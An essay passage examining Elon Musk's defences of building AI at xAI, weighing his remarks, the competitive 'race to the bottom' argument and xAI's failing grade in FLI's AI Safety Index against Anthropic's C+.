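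In July 2025, around the launch of xAI's Grok 4, Musk said that AI would "most likely" be good for humanity, and that he would want to be there to see it even if it turned out badly. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reports both remarks, along with his prediction that people will one day find it quaint that humans ever managed an economy. The first remark is a reason to build AI if he also thinks he would build it well, and he has argued since 2023 that a truth-seeking AI of the kind xAI wants to make would be the safest. The second is closer to resignation and may explain why he no longer tries to stop the technology, but it gives nobody else a reason to want him to build it.

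His other defence is that he would slow down if he could. The LessWrong post that urged him to sign the superintelligence statement criticises company heads who say this while insisting that coordination could never happen, which it calls "an awfully convenient belief". The belief may still be true, and the table shows why coordination is difficult. But in September 2026 the heads of three leading companies said on the same day that the industry should slow down, which was an excellent time for anyone who wanted coordination to propose terms.

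Musk has admitted that founding OpenAI to offset Google may have backfired. He started xAI for much the same reason, this time to offset OpenAI, and he has yet to explain convincingly why adding a competitor should work better the second time.

### What the race leaves unexplained

Tegmark told TIME that weak regulation had produced a "race to the bottom", in which companies neglect safety to release products sooner. His account is plausible as a description of the industry, and it fits the results of FLI's AI Safety Index, a recurring report in which an outside panel grades AI companies on their safety practices. In the summer of 2026 the highest-scoring company, Anthropic, earned only a C+.

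But xAI received a failing grade in the same index. Anthropic competes for many of the same customers, researchers and chips under the same weak regulation. Competition can explain why no company did well, but it cannot by itself explain why xAI did so much worse than Anthropic. The rest of the difference must come from something particular to xAI, and Musk's decisions are an obvious possible cause.

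Musk could reply that xAI faces more pressure than its competitors because it started late, and a company that is behind has more to gain from cutting corners. This is probably partly true, but Anthropic also had to catch up. It was founded in 2021, six years after OpenAI and only two years before xAI.

"Trapped" also fits Musk less well than it fits Altman. By 2023 Altman had a company that would fall behind if it stopped. Musk had no AI company until that March, and he had already signed the Asilomar principle against racing. He could have stayed out, though he would have had less say over how others built AI. He may have found that unacceptable, but entering the race was still a choice, and so is how much care xAI takes now.
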